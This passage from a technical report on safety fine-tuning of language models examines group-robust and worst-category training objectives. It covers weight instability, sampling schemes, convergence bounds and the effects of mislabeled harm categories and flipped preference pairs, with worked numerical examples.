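Another experiment, on when a model should call a tool, shows how limits that use no category labels can affect categories, though its categories are types of decision rather than types of harm. Average limits improved the model on requests it couldn't answer but made it worse at asking follow-up questions. Per-example limits improved both more evenly.

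The evidence for harm categories is weaker than the 96% makes it seem. Both the 96% and the refusal rate are averages over all the harmful prompts in a test, so a rare category could have stayed unsafe without changing them much. The ordinary prompts were general instructions, which are much easier to tell apart from harmful requests than look-alikes such as questions about hunting rifles. Including such questions would make limits on both sides harder to satisfy.

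### What each method needs

The table compares the options by what a developer has to supply and by the most likely way each one goes wrong.

| Method | Category labels in training | Settings to choose | Other requirements | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes | Weight step size | None | Keeps pushing on a category that is already safe enough |
| Limits per category | Yes | One limit per category | A way to measure harm, if the limits are on behaviour | Multipliers grow without end when limits conflict |
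| CVaR | No | Share of examples in the tail | Large batches or a learned threshold | Weight goes to odd or mislabeled examples |
| Chance constraint | No | Threshold and tolerated share | A safe reference model | A whole small category fits inside the tolerated share |
| Limits per example | No | Limit and price of relaxing it | A helpful reference model in the experiment above | One impossible example gets an ever larger multiplier |

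A developer who has category labels and knows how much failure each category can tolerate has good reason to prefer per-category limits, because only they express that knowledge directly. CVaR is more useful when the categories are unreliable or when the model's weakness may be to a style of request rather than a category. All three methods that train without labels still need them for testing, since an improvement on the worst 5% of prompts can leave any particular category unchanged.

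All of these methods assume that examples with high loss deserve more attention, but some results suggest otherwise. *CompassDPO* (2026) limits the influence of batches in which a few high-loss pairs dominate the update, and it weakens updates that conflict with the general direction of the safety preferences. On average across several outside benchmarks and two safety judges, it let through fewer harmful requests than any other DPO variant in the comparison. This doesn't refute category limits, because an average can improve while the worst category doesn't. A developer who wants to emphasize the worst examples should still include a baseline that gives them less weight.

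## Keeping the category weights stable

Any objective that raises the weight of a category the model handles poorly can raise it too far or too late. A single example may make a category's weight jump, or two categories may take turns holding nearly all the weight while the model gets better at one and worse at the other. The jumps do the most harm to small categories, even though worst-category training is supposed to help them.

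### What one weapons example can do

Ramesh and colleagues' group-robust DPO algorithm updates the category weights after every example. It divides each loss by the category's share of the data, which multiplies every weapons loss by 20 in the three-category example.

Suppose the weights are equal, the weight step size is 0.1, and the next example is a weapons request with a loss of 1.20. The weapons weight becomes

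$$q_{\text{weapons}} = \frac{e^{0.1 \times 20 \times 1.20}}{e^{0.1 \times 20 \times 1.20} + 1 + 1} = \frac{11.0}{13.0} \approx 0.85$$

The category's weight has gone from 0.33 to 0.85 in one step. The algorithm then multiplies the example's gradient by 20 and by the new weight, which makes this model update about 17 times the size of an ordinary step on the same example. With the old weight, the update would still be nearly seven times the ordinary size.

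Dividing by category share is correct on average, but the weights in any one run depend heavily on chance. After 20 draws, the weapons weight is about 0.15 if none of them was a weapons example, 0.67 if one was, and 0.96 if two were. More than a third of all runs of 20 draws contain no weapons example, and about a quarter contain two or more. The weights above assume that every category's loss stays at its mean. Real losses vary, and a single weapons example with a loss of 3.00 would push the weight to 0.995.

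Larger batches reduce the effect. If each step averages the scaled losses over 32 random examples, one weapons example raises the weapons weight only from 0.33 to about 0.35. The spike matters most when memory limits force very small batches, which can happen in preference training because every example contains two answers.

Large jumps can also occur at published settings. In one of their simulations of group-robust DPO, Ramesh and colleagues gave one group 20% of the pairs and used a weight step size of 0.5. If they ran the single-pair update as published, the first pair from the small group moved that group's weight from 0.50 to about 0.85. Their method still had the lowest worst-group error in those simulations, so jumps of this size don't always ruin the result, at least with eight possible answers and a linear model.

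### Drawing categories in proportion to their weight

Chen and colleagues avoid the oversized model step by sampling categories in proportion to their weights. The model takes an ordinary step on the sampled category, and only the weight update divides the loss by that category's probability.

The table compares four sampling methods on the running example, starting from equal weights with a step size of 0.1. The third column gives the standard deviation of the estimated weapons loss over repeated draws, assuming every weapons example has a loss of exactly 1.20. The last two columns describe a step that includes a weapons example.

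| How the sampler picks a category | Chance of a weapons example per step | Standard deviation of the estimate | New weapons weight | Size of the model step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By share of the data | 5% | 5.2 | 0.85 | 17 |
| All categories equally likely | 33% | 1.7 | 0.42 | 1.25 |
| By current category weight | 33% | 1.7 | 0.42 | 1 |
| One example from every category | 100% | 0 | 0.35 | 1 |

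Sampling by weight can destabilize the weights when one category's weight is very low. The table doesn't show this because its weights start out equal. Suppose fraud, with a loss of 0.40, has fallen to a weight of 0.005. The sampler picks it about once in 200 steps. When it does, the correction turns the loss into 0.40/0.005 = 80, and the fraud weight jumps to 0.94. The model then trains mostly on fraud for many steps, although fraud has the lowest loss of the three categories and didn't need the extra training.

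Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, remove these upward jumps. They use Exp3-IX, an algorithm for bandit problems, in which a player learns which of several slot machines pays best while trying one at a time. Only the category $k$ that the sampler has just picked gets a score:

$$s_k = \frac{1-\ell}{q_k + \gamma}, \qquad q_k \leftarrow \frac{q_k\, e^{-\eta_q s_k}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{-\eta_q s_j}}$$

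Here $\ell$ is the loss, which must lie between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is a small positive constant. The score is never negative, so a category can only lose weight when the sampler picks it, and it loses less if its loss was high. Hard categories gain on easy ones over many draws, but no single draw can move a category from a very low weight to the highest. The recommended $\gamma = \eta_q/2$ also keeps the exponent from exceeding 2, so one draw can cut a category's weight relative to the others by a factor of at most 7.4.

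Adding $\gamma$ biases the score slightly downward, especially for categories with low weights, but this bias keeps those categories from dropping out of training. Language-model losses can exceed 1, so a developer would have to rescale them. Answers judged 1 if unsafe and 0 if safe need no rescaling.

### Convergence theory

The exponential update is an instance of mirror descent, which generalizes gradient descent by measuring distance in a way suited to the variable it updates. For category weights, that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Theorists have studied how many examples the whole procedure needs to bring the worst-category loss within $\epsilon$ of its lowest achievable value. The table leaves out constants.

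| Examples per step | Gap after $T$ steps | Total examples for a gap of $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a category picked uniformly | $K\sqrt{\log K / T}$ | $K^2 \log K / \epsilon^2$ |
| One from each of the $K$ categories | $\sqrt{\log K / T}$ | $K \log K / \epsilon^2$ |
| One, from a category picked by weight, with Exp3-IX | $\sqrt{K \log K / T}$ | $K \log K / \epsilon^2$ |

The first row is from Sagawa and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues prove the other two. With ten categories, the newer methods need about a tenth as many examples for the same guarantee. The older method is slower because it corrects for uniform sampling by multiplying the loss by $K$, which can make the weight gradient $K$ times as large. An earlier lower bound shows that $K/\epsilon^2$ examples are necessary, so no algorithm can do much better than the newer methods.

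Sampling by data share has an even weaker guarantee when the categories are uneven. Ramesh and colleagues' squared error bounds contain a factor of $N/n_{\min}$ (20 in the running example) for sampling by share and $K$ (3) for uniform sampling, so sampling by share needs nearly seven times as many steps for the same bound. Their formal statement for uniform sampling omits a factor of $K$ that appears at the end of the proof. They nevertheless recommend sampling by share as the most numerically stable strategy they studied. Their survey data may help explain this, because the smallest country had 12% of the questions and no loss was multiplied by more than about 8.

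Most of these bounds describe the average over many training runs, but a developer usually has only one. Zhang and colleagues also prove bounds that hold with high probability. For the method that draws from every category, the bound that covers 95% of runs is nearly eight times as large as the bound on the average.

The proofs must also account for the weights affecting the model, which in turn affects the losses that set the next weights. According to Zhang and colleagues, two groups overlooked this dependence in 2022. Soma and colleagues analyzed the weight updates as if the sequence of losses did not react to them. Haghtalab and colleagues drew one example per category and reused those examples for $K$ steps. By the third step, the model has responded to the reused examples, so their losses no longer give a fair estimate of the category losses. The same objection applies to evaluating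 a few examples per category and reusing them to update the weights for the next several steps, a shortcut developers may find tempting.

Zhang and colleagues treat categories of unequal size as a separate case. On the running example, one of their methods would take 50 steps, each with 14 fraud examples, 5 self-harm examples and 1 weapons example, and average the losses within each category. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the error on category $k$ then shrinks roughly as $1/n_{\min} + 1/\sqrt{n_k}$, which gives 0.06 for fraud and 0.16 for weapons. A simpler method, which includes each category in a step with probability proportional to its size, gives 0.53 for weapons. Both methods get these rates by multiplying each category's loss by a factor that depends on the category's size. This sets a tighter standard for large categories than for small ones, which is a different goal from protecting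 performance on weapons.

Like the earlier theorems, these results assume a convex loss and averaged parameters. For language models, the theory is a reason to prefer one sampling scheme to another, but it doesn't predict how well training will go.

### How the model and the weights chase each other

The category weights can swing even when the losses are exact. For example, a hypothetical model might have one parameter $\theta$ and two categories with losses $0.50 + \theta$ and $0.50 - \theta$, so improving one category worsens the other by the same amount. The worst-category loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$, where it equals 0.50.

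Training starts with equal weights and $\theta = 0.20$, which gives losses of 0.70 and 0.30. The first category gains weight, which lowers $\theta$. Its weight grows at every step until the losses meet at 0.50, where it peaks. $\theta$ therefore keeps falling past zero and turns back only when the weights are equal again. The losses are then 0.30 and 0.70, and the same thing happens in the other direction.

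The table shows the cycle for two weight step sizes, assuming $\theta$ changes by 0.01 per step when one category has all the weight.

| Weight step size | Range of the first category's weight | Range of its loss | Steps per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 to 0.79 | 0.30 to 0.70 | about 210 |
| 1 | 0.005 to 0.995 | 0.30 to 0.70 | about 95 |

A smaller weight step size $\eta_q$ makes the weights swing more slowly and over a smaller range, but the losses swing just as far. For small swings, a cycle lasts about $2\pi/\sqrt{\eta_\theta\,\eta_q}$ steps, where $\eta_\theta$ is the model's step size. The average of $\theta$ over a full cycle is zero, so a model with averaged parameters would have the ideal loss of 0.50 on both categories, while the last model could have a worst-category loss of 0.70. This is why the convergence theorems apply to averages.

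Real categories conflict less than these two, since learning to refuse fraud requests usually helps the model refuse weapons requests too. Real losses also flatten as they fall, which damps the swings. The conflict is probably strongest between a harmful group and the harmless requests that resemble it, because more weight on the harmful group makes the model refuse more and more weight on the harmless one makes it refuse less.

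### Recognizing trouble in the logs

A developer should record every category's weight, training loss and held-out loss, along with the size of the model's gradient before any clipping. The effective number of categories, $1/\sum_k q_k^2$, summarizes the weights in one number. It equals 3 when three categories share the weight equally and 1 when one category has all of it. After the spike in the running example, it is 1.4.

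A weight near 1 can be correct. If weapons is the hardest category throughout training, the worst-category objective puts all the weight on it. But if fraud has become the worst category and weapons still has most of the weight, the weights are updating too slowly. If the weapons loss stays high and flat however much weight it gets, extra training on weapons isn't helping, and the developer should check for contradictory targets or wrong labels.

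Weights can alternate between categories because of noise or because of the chase described above. Noise produces sudden jumps when a batch happens to contain a rare category, followed by a slow decline. The chase produces smooth waves, in which a category's weight peaks after its loss has already fallen to the level of the others. Larger or better balanced batches reduce the noise but have little effect on the chase.

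The third warning sign is that the worst category's loss keeps falling while its unsafe response rate stays the same. This can happen even when the weights are steady, and no stabilizing technique will fix it. The log therefore also needs each category's unsafe response rate, measured on the model's own answers.

### Smaller steps and better batches

Lowering the weight step size is the easiest remedy. For Exp3-IX, the theory gives a rough starting point of $\eta_q = \sqrt{\ln K/(KT)}$, which is about 0.011 with three categories and 3,000 single-example steps. With that value, the weapons weight in the spike example would rise only to 0.39, but the model step would still be about eight times the normal size because the gradient still includes the factor of 20.

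In a short fine-tuning run, a small step size also gives the category weights little time to adapt, so the developer ends up with something close to balanced sampling but with extra code. One option is to shrink the step size during training in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the step number. Zhang and colleagues show that this slows convergence only by a logarithmic factor and allows training to stop at any point. But the weights then move fastest at the start, which is a poor fit for preference training because every category has the same DPO loss at the first step and early differences are mostly noise.

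Balanced batches address the cause of the spike. If each batch of 32 contains 10 or 11 weapons examples, the developer can use the category's mean loss without a factor of 20. This carries the same risk of memorization as balanced sampling. The number of groups also limits the method. Fourteen harm categories, each with a look-alike group, make 28 groups, so a batch of 32 has room for about one example per group. Accumulating gradients over several batches before each update gives steadier estimates but fewer updates for the same computation.

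Fixing the number of examples per group is better than drawing groups at random with equal probability. With 12 groups and a batch of 16, as in the filter Kim and colleagues trained, random draws leave any given group out of about one batch in four.

A moving average smooths the category losses before they reach the weights. If each new average is 90% of the old average plus 10% of the latest loss, the standard deviation of independent noise falls by a factor of about 4.4. But the average also lags about nine steps behind the model, and this lag amplifies smooth oscillations in the weights and losses. In the invented two-category game with a weight step size of 0.1, small swings would more than double in size with each cycle.

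### Clipping, floors and caps

Gradient clipping scales down any gradient whose size exceeds a limit. It would prevent the 17-fold step but undo much of the weighting. Suppose every example has a gradient of size 1 before weighting, and the limit is 1. With the category weights from the spike, clipping would cut each weapons step from 17 to 1 and leave the small fraud and self-harm steps unchanged. Weapons examples would still appear in only 5% of the steps, so their share of the training signal would fall from 85% to about 25%, less than they would have with equal category weights. A developer who relies on clipping should log how often it applies in each category.

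Clipping the losses that drive the weights has a similar flaw. If the developer limits the scaled loss to 5, each weapons loss counts as 5 instead of 24. The average weapons loss then appears to be 0.25, lower than the average fraud loss, so the update moves weight away from weapons. Clipping can work with a well-chosen limit, though. According to Zhang and colleagues, Carmon and Hausler clipped the weight gradient in 2022 and reached, on average over runs, the same $K \log K/\epsilon^2$ rate as the newer methods.

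A floor keeps every category's weight above some minimum, and its main benefit is that a neglected category regains weight faster when its loss rises. Suppose two categories have weights of 0.999 and 0.001, and the neglected one's loss rises to 0.30 above the other's. With a weight step size of 0.1, the two weights take about 230 steps to become equal. A floor of 0.05 shortens that to about 98. With many categories, however, the floors take up most of the available weight. Fourteen floors of 0.05 use 0.70 of the total, so the worst category can never get more than 0.35, which is its own floor plus the remaining 0.30.

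A cap limits the highest weight. Zhang and colleagues arrive at caps by minimizing the average loss of the $k$ worst categories instead of the single worst, which is the same as allowing no weight above $1/k$. With $k = 2$, the objective in the running example is the mean of the weapons and self-harm losses, 0.90. They propose this objective for cases where one outlier would otherwise dominate training. It gives weaker protection, since the model can lower the objective by improving on self-harm instead of weapons. A cap also doesn't change the scaling factor, so with a cap of 0.5, the weapons example in the spike would still produce a model step ten times the normal size.

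### Trading the worst category against the average

Mixing the average loss back into the worst-category objective, as *SFT-GO* does, acts as a floor and a cap at once. In Ramesh and colleagues' version, $\chi$ is the share of the worst category, and the developer chooses the fixed weights $\mu_k$, which sum to one, that define the average:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k L_k(\theta) + \chi \max_k L_k(\theta) = \max_{q \in \Delta_K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[(1-\chi)\mu_k + \chi q_k\big] L_k(\theta)$$

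The weights $q_k$ follow the usual exponential update, and the model trains on the mixture in square brackets on the right-hand side. Setting $\chi = 0$ gives training with fixed weights, and $\chi = 1$ gives the plain worst-category objective.

The choice of $\mu_k$ matters as much as $\chi$. With $\chi = 0.5$ and the data shares as fixed weights, the effective weight on weapons can range from 0.025 to 0.525 and the weight on fraud from 0.35 to 0.85. With equal fixed weights, every category's weight can range from 0.17 to 0.67. A developer could also base $\mu_k$ on how often users make each kind of request.

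In the spike example, the mixture with data shares would reduce the weapons weight from 0.85 to 0.45 and the model step from 17 times the normal size to 9 times. The underlying weights $q_k$ can still swing just as widely, and a category whose underlying weight has fallen close to zero still regains it slowly. The floor only guarantees that the model keeps training on that category in the meantime.

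Ramesh and colleagues did not test this objective and leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work. A developer can tune $\chi$ like any other hyperparameter, for example by training at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The run at $\chi = 0$ keeps the category weights fixed and is the baseline that the other runs have to beat.

### Averaging models and choosing when to stop

Zhang and colleagues give a formula that updates a running average of the model's parameters at each training step, so the developer stores only one extra copy of the trainable parameters. When the loss is non-convex, however, the average of two good models can be a bad model. A reasonable compromise is to average only the last part of the run, over at least one full swing of the category weights. The developer should evaluate the averaged model like any other candidate.

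Published language-model experiments have mostly kept the final model. Ramesh and colleagues prove their theorem for the average of all the models, but their algorithm returns the last one. Kim and colleagues kept the model from the final epoch, and Chen and colleagues evaluated their final models.

An alternative to stabilizing the weights is to save checkpoints and keep the one with the best worst-category result on held-out requests. If the run oscillates with a 200-step cycle, a rule that stops training after 50 steps without improvement may stop at a bad point in the cycle, so the rule needs to wait longer. The held-out set also takes examples from rare categories that could have been used for training. The final comparison needs fresh prompts, because the best of 20 noisy checkpoint scores is partly luck.

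In their survey experiment, Ramesh and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of 10 and halved the weight step size whenever the worst group's validation loss had not improved for 4,000 iterations. They credit these adjustments with making training stable, but they did not run the experiment without them.

### Measurements from language-model training

In Ramesh and colleagues' survey experiment, weight moved towards the two countries with the worst performance, as intended, but the settings were cautious. With a weight step size of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, the first pair from the smallest country would have raised that country's weight by only about 1%. The experiment shows that the weights can stay stable, but it does not show how close the method came to instability.

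Kim and colleagues published the most complete recipe for a safety model. They used a weight step size of 0.01, group-balanced batches and a gradient norm limit of 1.0. They also kept a moving average of each group's loss, although they describe the weight update as using the current batch's loss. These settings may have left the weights close to equal. Over roughly 780 training steps, a group whose loss stayed 0.10 above all the others would have gone from a weight of 0.08 to only about 0.17. This could partly explain why group DRO hardly improved on balanced batches in their tests.

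Their results also show how much training seeds can matter. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy was 17 to 20 points when 99.5% of the training prompts were in standard English, but at most 1 point for every method when 99.0% were. At 99.5%, the methods without adaptive weights varied about as much as group DRO, so steadier weights would probably not have fixed the instability.

The gains of the stabilized method in *STaR-DRO* suggest that stabilizing the weights can still help on a larger model. However, none of these experiments used harm categories as groups. No published work appears to show how the weights of harm categories change during training, or how much the unsafe response rate in the worst category varies between seeds. A developer who uses these methods for safety will have to measure both.

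## How wrong labels distort the category weights

Every method that shifts weight between categories relies on two labels for each example, one for its harm category and one for which answer is safe. Mistakes in either label change the category losses, and the weights depend on those losses. Wrong category labels usually leave a rare category with too little weight. Wrong safety labels tend to give a category too much weight, which can make the model less safe.

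### Fraud examples in the weapons category

Suppose a classifier files 5% of the fraud examples in the running example under weapons. The weapons category then contains its own 50 examples, with a mean loss of 1.20, and 35 fraud examples with a mean loss of 0.40. Its measured loss is

$$\frac{50 \times 1.20 + 35 \times 0.40}{85} \approx 0.87$$

Only 50 of the 85 examples labeled as weapons, or 59%, are about weapons. The wrong labels reduce the weight on real weapons examples in two ways, because the category gets less weight and shares it with misfiled fraud examples. Starting from equal weights, one group DRO update with a step size of 1 would give weapons a weight of 0.50 with correct labels. With the wrong labels, the category gets 0.42, and real weapons examples get 59% of that, or 0.25. Each misfiled fraud example counts about 12 times as much as a correctly filed one.

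If an error rate $\varepsilon$ moves examples from a large category of size $n_{\text{large}}$ into a small one of size $n_{\text{small}}$, the wrong examples make up this share of the small category:

$$c = \frac{\varepsilon\, n_{\text{large}}}{n_{\text{small}} + \varepsilon\, n_{\text{large}}}$$

The damage depends as much on the categories' relative sizes as on the error rate. If the large category has 50 times as many examples as the small one, misfiling 1% of them into the small category means a third of the examples there are wrong. Errors in the other direction barely change the large category's loss. Filing 5 of the 50 weapons examples under fraud raises the fraud loss from 0.400 to 0.406, but each of those five gets only about 3% of the weight of a weapons example that was filed correctly.

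A high enough error rate also changes which category looks worst. If 150 of the 700 fraud examples (21%) were mislabeled as weapons, the measured weapons loss would be 0.60, equal to the self-harm loss. Mislabeling also breaks the guarantee that the average loss on any mix of requests stays below the worst-category loss, because the guarantee holds for the categories as labeled, not for the true categories.

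A fraud request paired with a refusal is still a good training example when it is labeled with the wrong category, so these labeling mistakes don't teach the model wrong answers.

### Flipped preference pairs

In a flipped pair, the harmful answer carries the "preferred" label. Suppose a share $\rho$ of a category's pairs are flipped at random and the model has no way to tell which. If $s$ is the DPO margin multiplied by $\beta$, and every pair has the same margin, the category's average loss is

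$$L(s) = -(1-\rho)\log\sigma(s) - \rho\log\sigma(-s)$$

The derivative is zero when $\sigma(s) = 1-\rho$, so the lowest possible loss is

$$L_{\min} = -(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho) - \rho\log\rho$$

With 20% of the pairs flipped, this floor is 0.50. The table shows what happens to a category that has reached its floor while the other two have losses of 0.20. The last column gives the result of 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.01, starting from equal weights.

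| Flipped pairs | Lowest possible loss | Margin at that loss | Category weight after 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | 2.9 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 2.2 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.8 | 0.97 |

At the loss floor, the updates from correct and flipped pairs cancel out, so the model learns nothing about this category from more weight, and the other categories get less training.

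Extra weight on a noisy category does harm once the model is more accurate than the labels. Training on other categories might strengthen the model's preference for safe answers in the noisy category, raising the margin there to 3. The category's loss rises from 0.50 to 0.65, because the loss increases more on the flipped pairs than it falls on the correct ones. Worst-category training then gives the category more weight, which pulls the margin back towards 1.4.

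The model can push a small category's loss below the floor by memorizing its labels. If 10 of the 50 weapons pairs are flipped and training makes many passes over them, the model can learn all 50, including the 10 harmful preferences. The weapons loss and weight then fall, and nothing in the training log shows a problem.

Supervised fine-tuning has the same floor for the choice between refusing and complying, as the earlier example of contradictory targets showed.

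### How often people and guard models disagree

Annotators often disagree on the harm category. In *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (2024), three crowdworkers sorted each video into six harm categories, and for 39% of the videos they classed as harmful, no category got two votes. Videos are harder to sort than short requests, so the figure for chat data may be lower. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety data set for training guard models, uses the category that most annotators chose and breaks ties at random. Under group DRO, that random choice could decide whether a request counts fully towards fraud or fully towards weapons.

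Overlapping definitions cause some of this disagreement. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.41 between the labels for discrimination and for hate speech. Using guard models instead doesn't resolve the disagreement, because they differ even on the simpler question of whether something is harmful. The two judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* that agreed most had a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. The three judges that labeled requests and answers for *SafeAtlas-VL* also disagreed often, but human reviewers found 94.3% of 4,500 checked instances correct.

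Safety labels are also uncertain. The BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed on whether an answer was safe in 82% of cases, but on which of two answers was less harmful in only 61%. If two annotators err independently at the same rate $e$, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. The two figures then imply error rates of about 10% and 27%. A majority vote of three annotators would cut the 27% to about 17%, which still leaves a loss floor of 0.46. These are rough estimates, because annotators can share a mistake and some pairs have no correct answer. Ji and colleagues required annotators to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, so much of the disagreement about harm probably concerns pairs in which both answers are safe or both are unsafe.

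Annotators also apply different thresholds. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one annotator marked 161 prompt-and-answer pairs as harmful and the other marked 103. Most of their disagreements were over malicious prompts with safe answers. A developer who switched annotators halfway through a data set would get different labels for the same kind of data.

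For worst-category training, uneven disagreement among annotators is worse than high average disagreement, because each category then has its own loss floor. *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, reports an average kappa of 0.31 on whether an answer is harmful, but only 0.09 for pity and 0.18 for erasure. Its annotators rated erasure prompts among the most harmful. Agreement was much more even in *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, where kappa between GPT-4o and human annotators ranged from 0.56 for ambiguous prompts to 0.71 for harmful instructions.

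Borderline requests have noisy labels. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 on prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified, and most of the disagreements were between neighbouring points on a four-point scale. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are borderline by design, so their groups are likely to have more wrong labels than groups of plainly harmful requests.

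### Training with wrong labels

Chen and colleagues tested how wrong group labels affect the safety training of a language model. They randomly swapped 10% of the examples between their "vulnerable" and "invulnerable" groups, and the harmful score rose from 20.0% to 21.1%, still well below the 26.4% without grouping. They attribute the small increase to group DRO's robustness to imperfect groups.

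The test provides little evidence about rare categories. It swaps examples one for one, so each group keeps its size and a small group isn't overwhelmed by mislabeled examples from a larger one. In the running example, swapping 5 weapons examples for 5 fraud examples lowers the measured weapons loss only from 1.20 to 1.12, and 90% of the category's weight still goes to weapons examples. A classifier that labels 5% of the fraud examples as weapons distorts the loss and the weight far more. With 14 harm categories, examples from several large ones can also be mislabeled as the same small one. The test covered only one model and one task, and a one-point difference is within the sampling error for 1,000 instructions.

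*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* tested higher noise levels in classification, corrupting between 1% and 50% of the group labels on three image benchmarks and one text benchmark while leaving the class labels alone. Group DRO and balanced sampling got worse once the noise exceeded 10%, but still beat average-loss training. Even with half the group labels wrong, some set of group weights would almost have undone the imbalance in the training data. Likewise, in the running example, a weight of 0.85 on the contaminated weapons category would give real weapons examples the 0.50 they had with clean labels. But group DRO has to find that weight using the category's measured loss, which the wrong labels have lowered.

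Worst-group training with completely random groups generally did worse than average-loss training, so a developer whose category labels are close to random is better off without a worst-category objective.

Wrong class labels do far more damage than wrong group labels. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped a share of the training labels in two image benchmarks and compared group DRO with their own method, POTER. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

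| Benchmark and method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| Waterbirds, POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |
| CelebA, group DRO | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| CelebA, POTER | 90.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 78.2 |

The table has no results for average-loss training with noisy labels, so it doesn't show whether noise makes group DRO worse than that baseline. Part of the drop may come from how these benchmarks define groups, which depends on the class label. If the groups are assigned from the noisy labels, a land bird on land mislabeled "water bird" also joins the rare group of water birds on land. Similarly, in safety data, a harmful weapons request mislabeled "harmless" enters the look-alike group with a helpful answer as its target.

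POTER compares each training image with a small, clean reference set, using features from a pre-trained network instead of the loss, and gives more weight to images that resemble the rare-group examples of the same class. A land bird mislabelled "water bird" doesn't resemble the reference water birds, so it gets little weight. When Jo and colleagues put all the noise in the rare groups and made 60% of those labels wrong, POTER's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 78.3%. A rival method that corrects labels using each example's nearest neighbours fell to 7.5%, presumably because most of the neighbours were mislabelled too. For harm categories, the reference set would be a few dozen carefully checked requests per category.

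*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports good results on images with 10% and 20% label noise from a method that selects high-loss examples. Its explanation is that mislabeled examples have erratic losses while rare-group examples have consistently high ones, so the method keeps finding the rare group. This reasoning doesn't carry over to category weights, because erratic losses average out over a category into a steady floor, such as the 0.50 above, and group DRO weights categories by their average loss.

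### Remedies for wrong category labels

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) assumes a limit $\gamma_k$ on the share of examples labeled as group $k$ that have the wrong label. Training must then meet its targets on every distribution within a distance $\gamma_k$ of the labeled group, where the distance is the share of examples one would have to replace. In worst-category training, this would mean using each category's highest loss among those distributions. In the running example, the 35 fraud examples make up 41% of the labeled weapons category, and replacing them with examples that have a loss of 1.20 recovers the true weapons loss.

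It is easy to choose the wrong $\gamma_k$. In the running example, 0% of weapons examples are mislabeled, but 41% of the examples labeled as weapons are fraud. The paper's limit protects the category only when the labeled and true groups are about the same size. For a rare category, the developer should instead estimate what share of the examples with that label belong to other categories.

The method also makes wrong safety labels more harmful, because it can replace a category's examples with the highest-loss examples anywhere in the data. If a mislabeled fraud pair has a loss of 5.00, the worst case puts 41% of the weapons category's weight on that pair, and the weapons loss becomes 2.76.

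*Soft labels.* In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023), each example counts towards every group in proportion to its probability of belonging there. The loss of category $k$ becomes

$$L_k = \frac{\sum_i p_{ik}\,\ell_i}{\sum_i p_{ik}}$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to category $k$. Suppose a classifier gives the real weapons examples a 90% probability of being about weapons, and the 35 misfiled fraud examples 60%. The measured weapons loss is then 0.95 instead of 0.87, and 68% of the category's weight reaches real weapons examples instead of 59%. If the classifier also gives each of the other 665 fraud examples a 1% probability, most of the gain disappears (0.90 and 62%). Soft labels therefore need a classifier that knows when it is unsure and gives clear cases a probability very close to zero. Annotators' votes may serve better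 where several people labeled each example. A request with two votes for fraud and one for weapons would count two thirds and one third.

A developer may have reliable labels for only part of the data. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) trains against the least favourable assignment of the unlabeled examples to groups, within limits such as known group proportions. If the true assignment is within those limits, the resulting loss is an upper bound on the real worst-group loss. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) needs no group labels. It infers hidden subclasses from the data and then runs group DRO on them, but the upper bound is no longer guaranteed because the inferred groups may be unrelated to the real ones. In Jian and Yang's preference-training experiments, applying group weights to clusters found by an algorithm made almost no difference.

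*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* uses a small set with group labels to choose a weight for each example in the rest of the data. When the class labels of the larger set contained errors, nearly all mislabeled examples from rare groups got weights close to zero. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly even when 40% of those class labels were wrong. Like POTER, the method gives some reason to spend the labeling budget on a few good examples per category instead of many doubtful ones, though neither has been tested on refusals.

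### Remedies for wrong safety labels

Outlier-robust DRO sets aside a small share of the highest-loss examples before computing the worst case. *Contextures* (2025) illustrates the benefit on COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants. Two robust objectives without group labels, one of them CVaR, had lower average and worst-group accuracy than average-loss training, and their results fluctuated during training. An outlier-robust version, DORO, performed much better and fluctuated less.

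Trimming the 5% of examples with the highest losses across the whole data set could remove all 50 weapons examples. Trimming within each category avoids that, and it works well against flipped pairs when the model has learned the right behaviour. At a margin of 3, the correct pairs have a loss of 0.05 and the flipped ones 3.05, so trimming the top 20% removes exactly the flipped pairs. But hard requests have high losses too. If the weapons category again consisted of 40 firearms requests and 10 much harder ones about explosives, trimming the top 20% would remove every explosives request, and the category would look safe.

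If the flip rate $\rho$ is known, the developer can correct the loss instead of removing examples. With $\ell(s) = -\log\sigma(s)$, the corrected loss on a pair is

$$\tilde\ell(s) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell(s) - \rho\,\ell(-s)}{1-2\rho}$$

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. At a margin of 3 with 20% flips, the ordinary category loss is 0.65 and the corrected loss is 0.05, so the category no longer gains weight. The corrected loss on a single pair is noisier, at −0.95 for a correct label and 4.05 for a flipped one, so a small category needs many pairs per update to average out the noise. The developer would also need a separate flip rate for each category.

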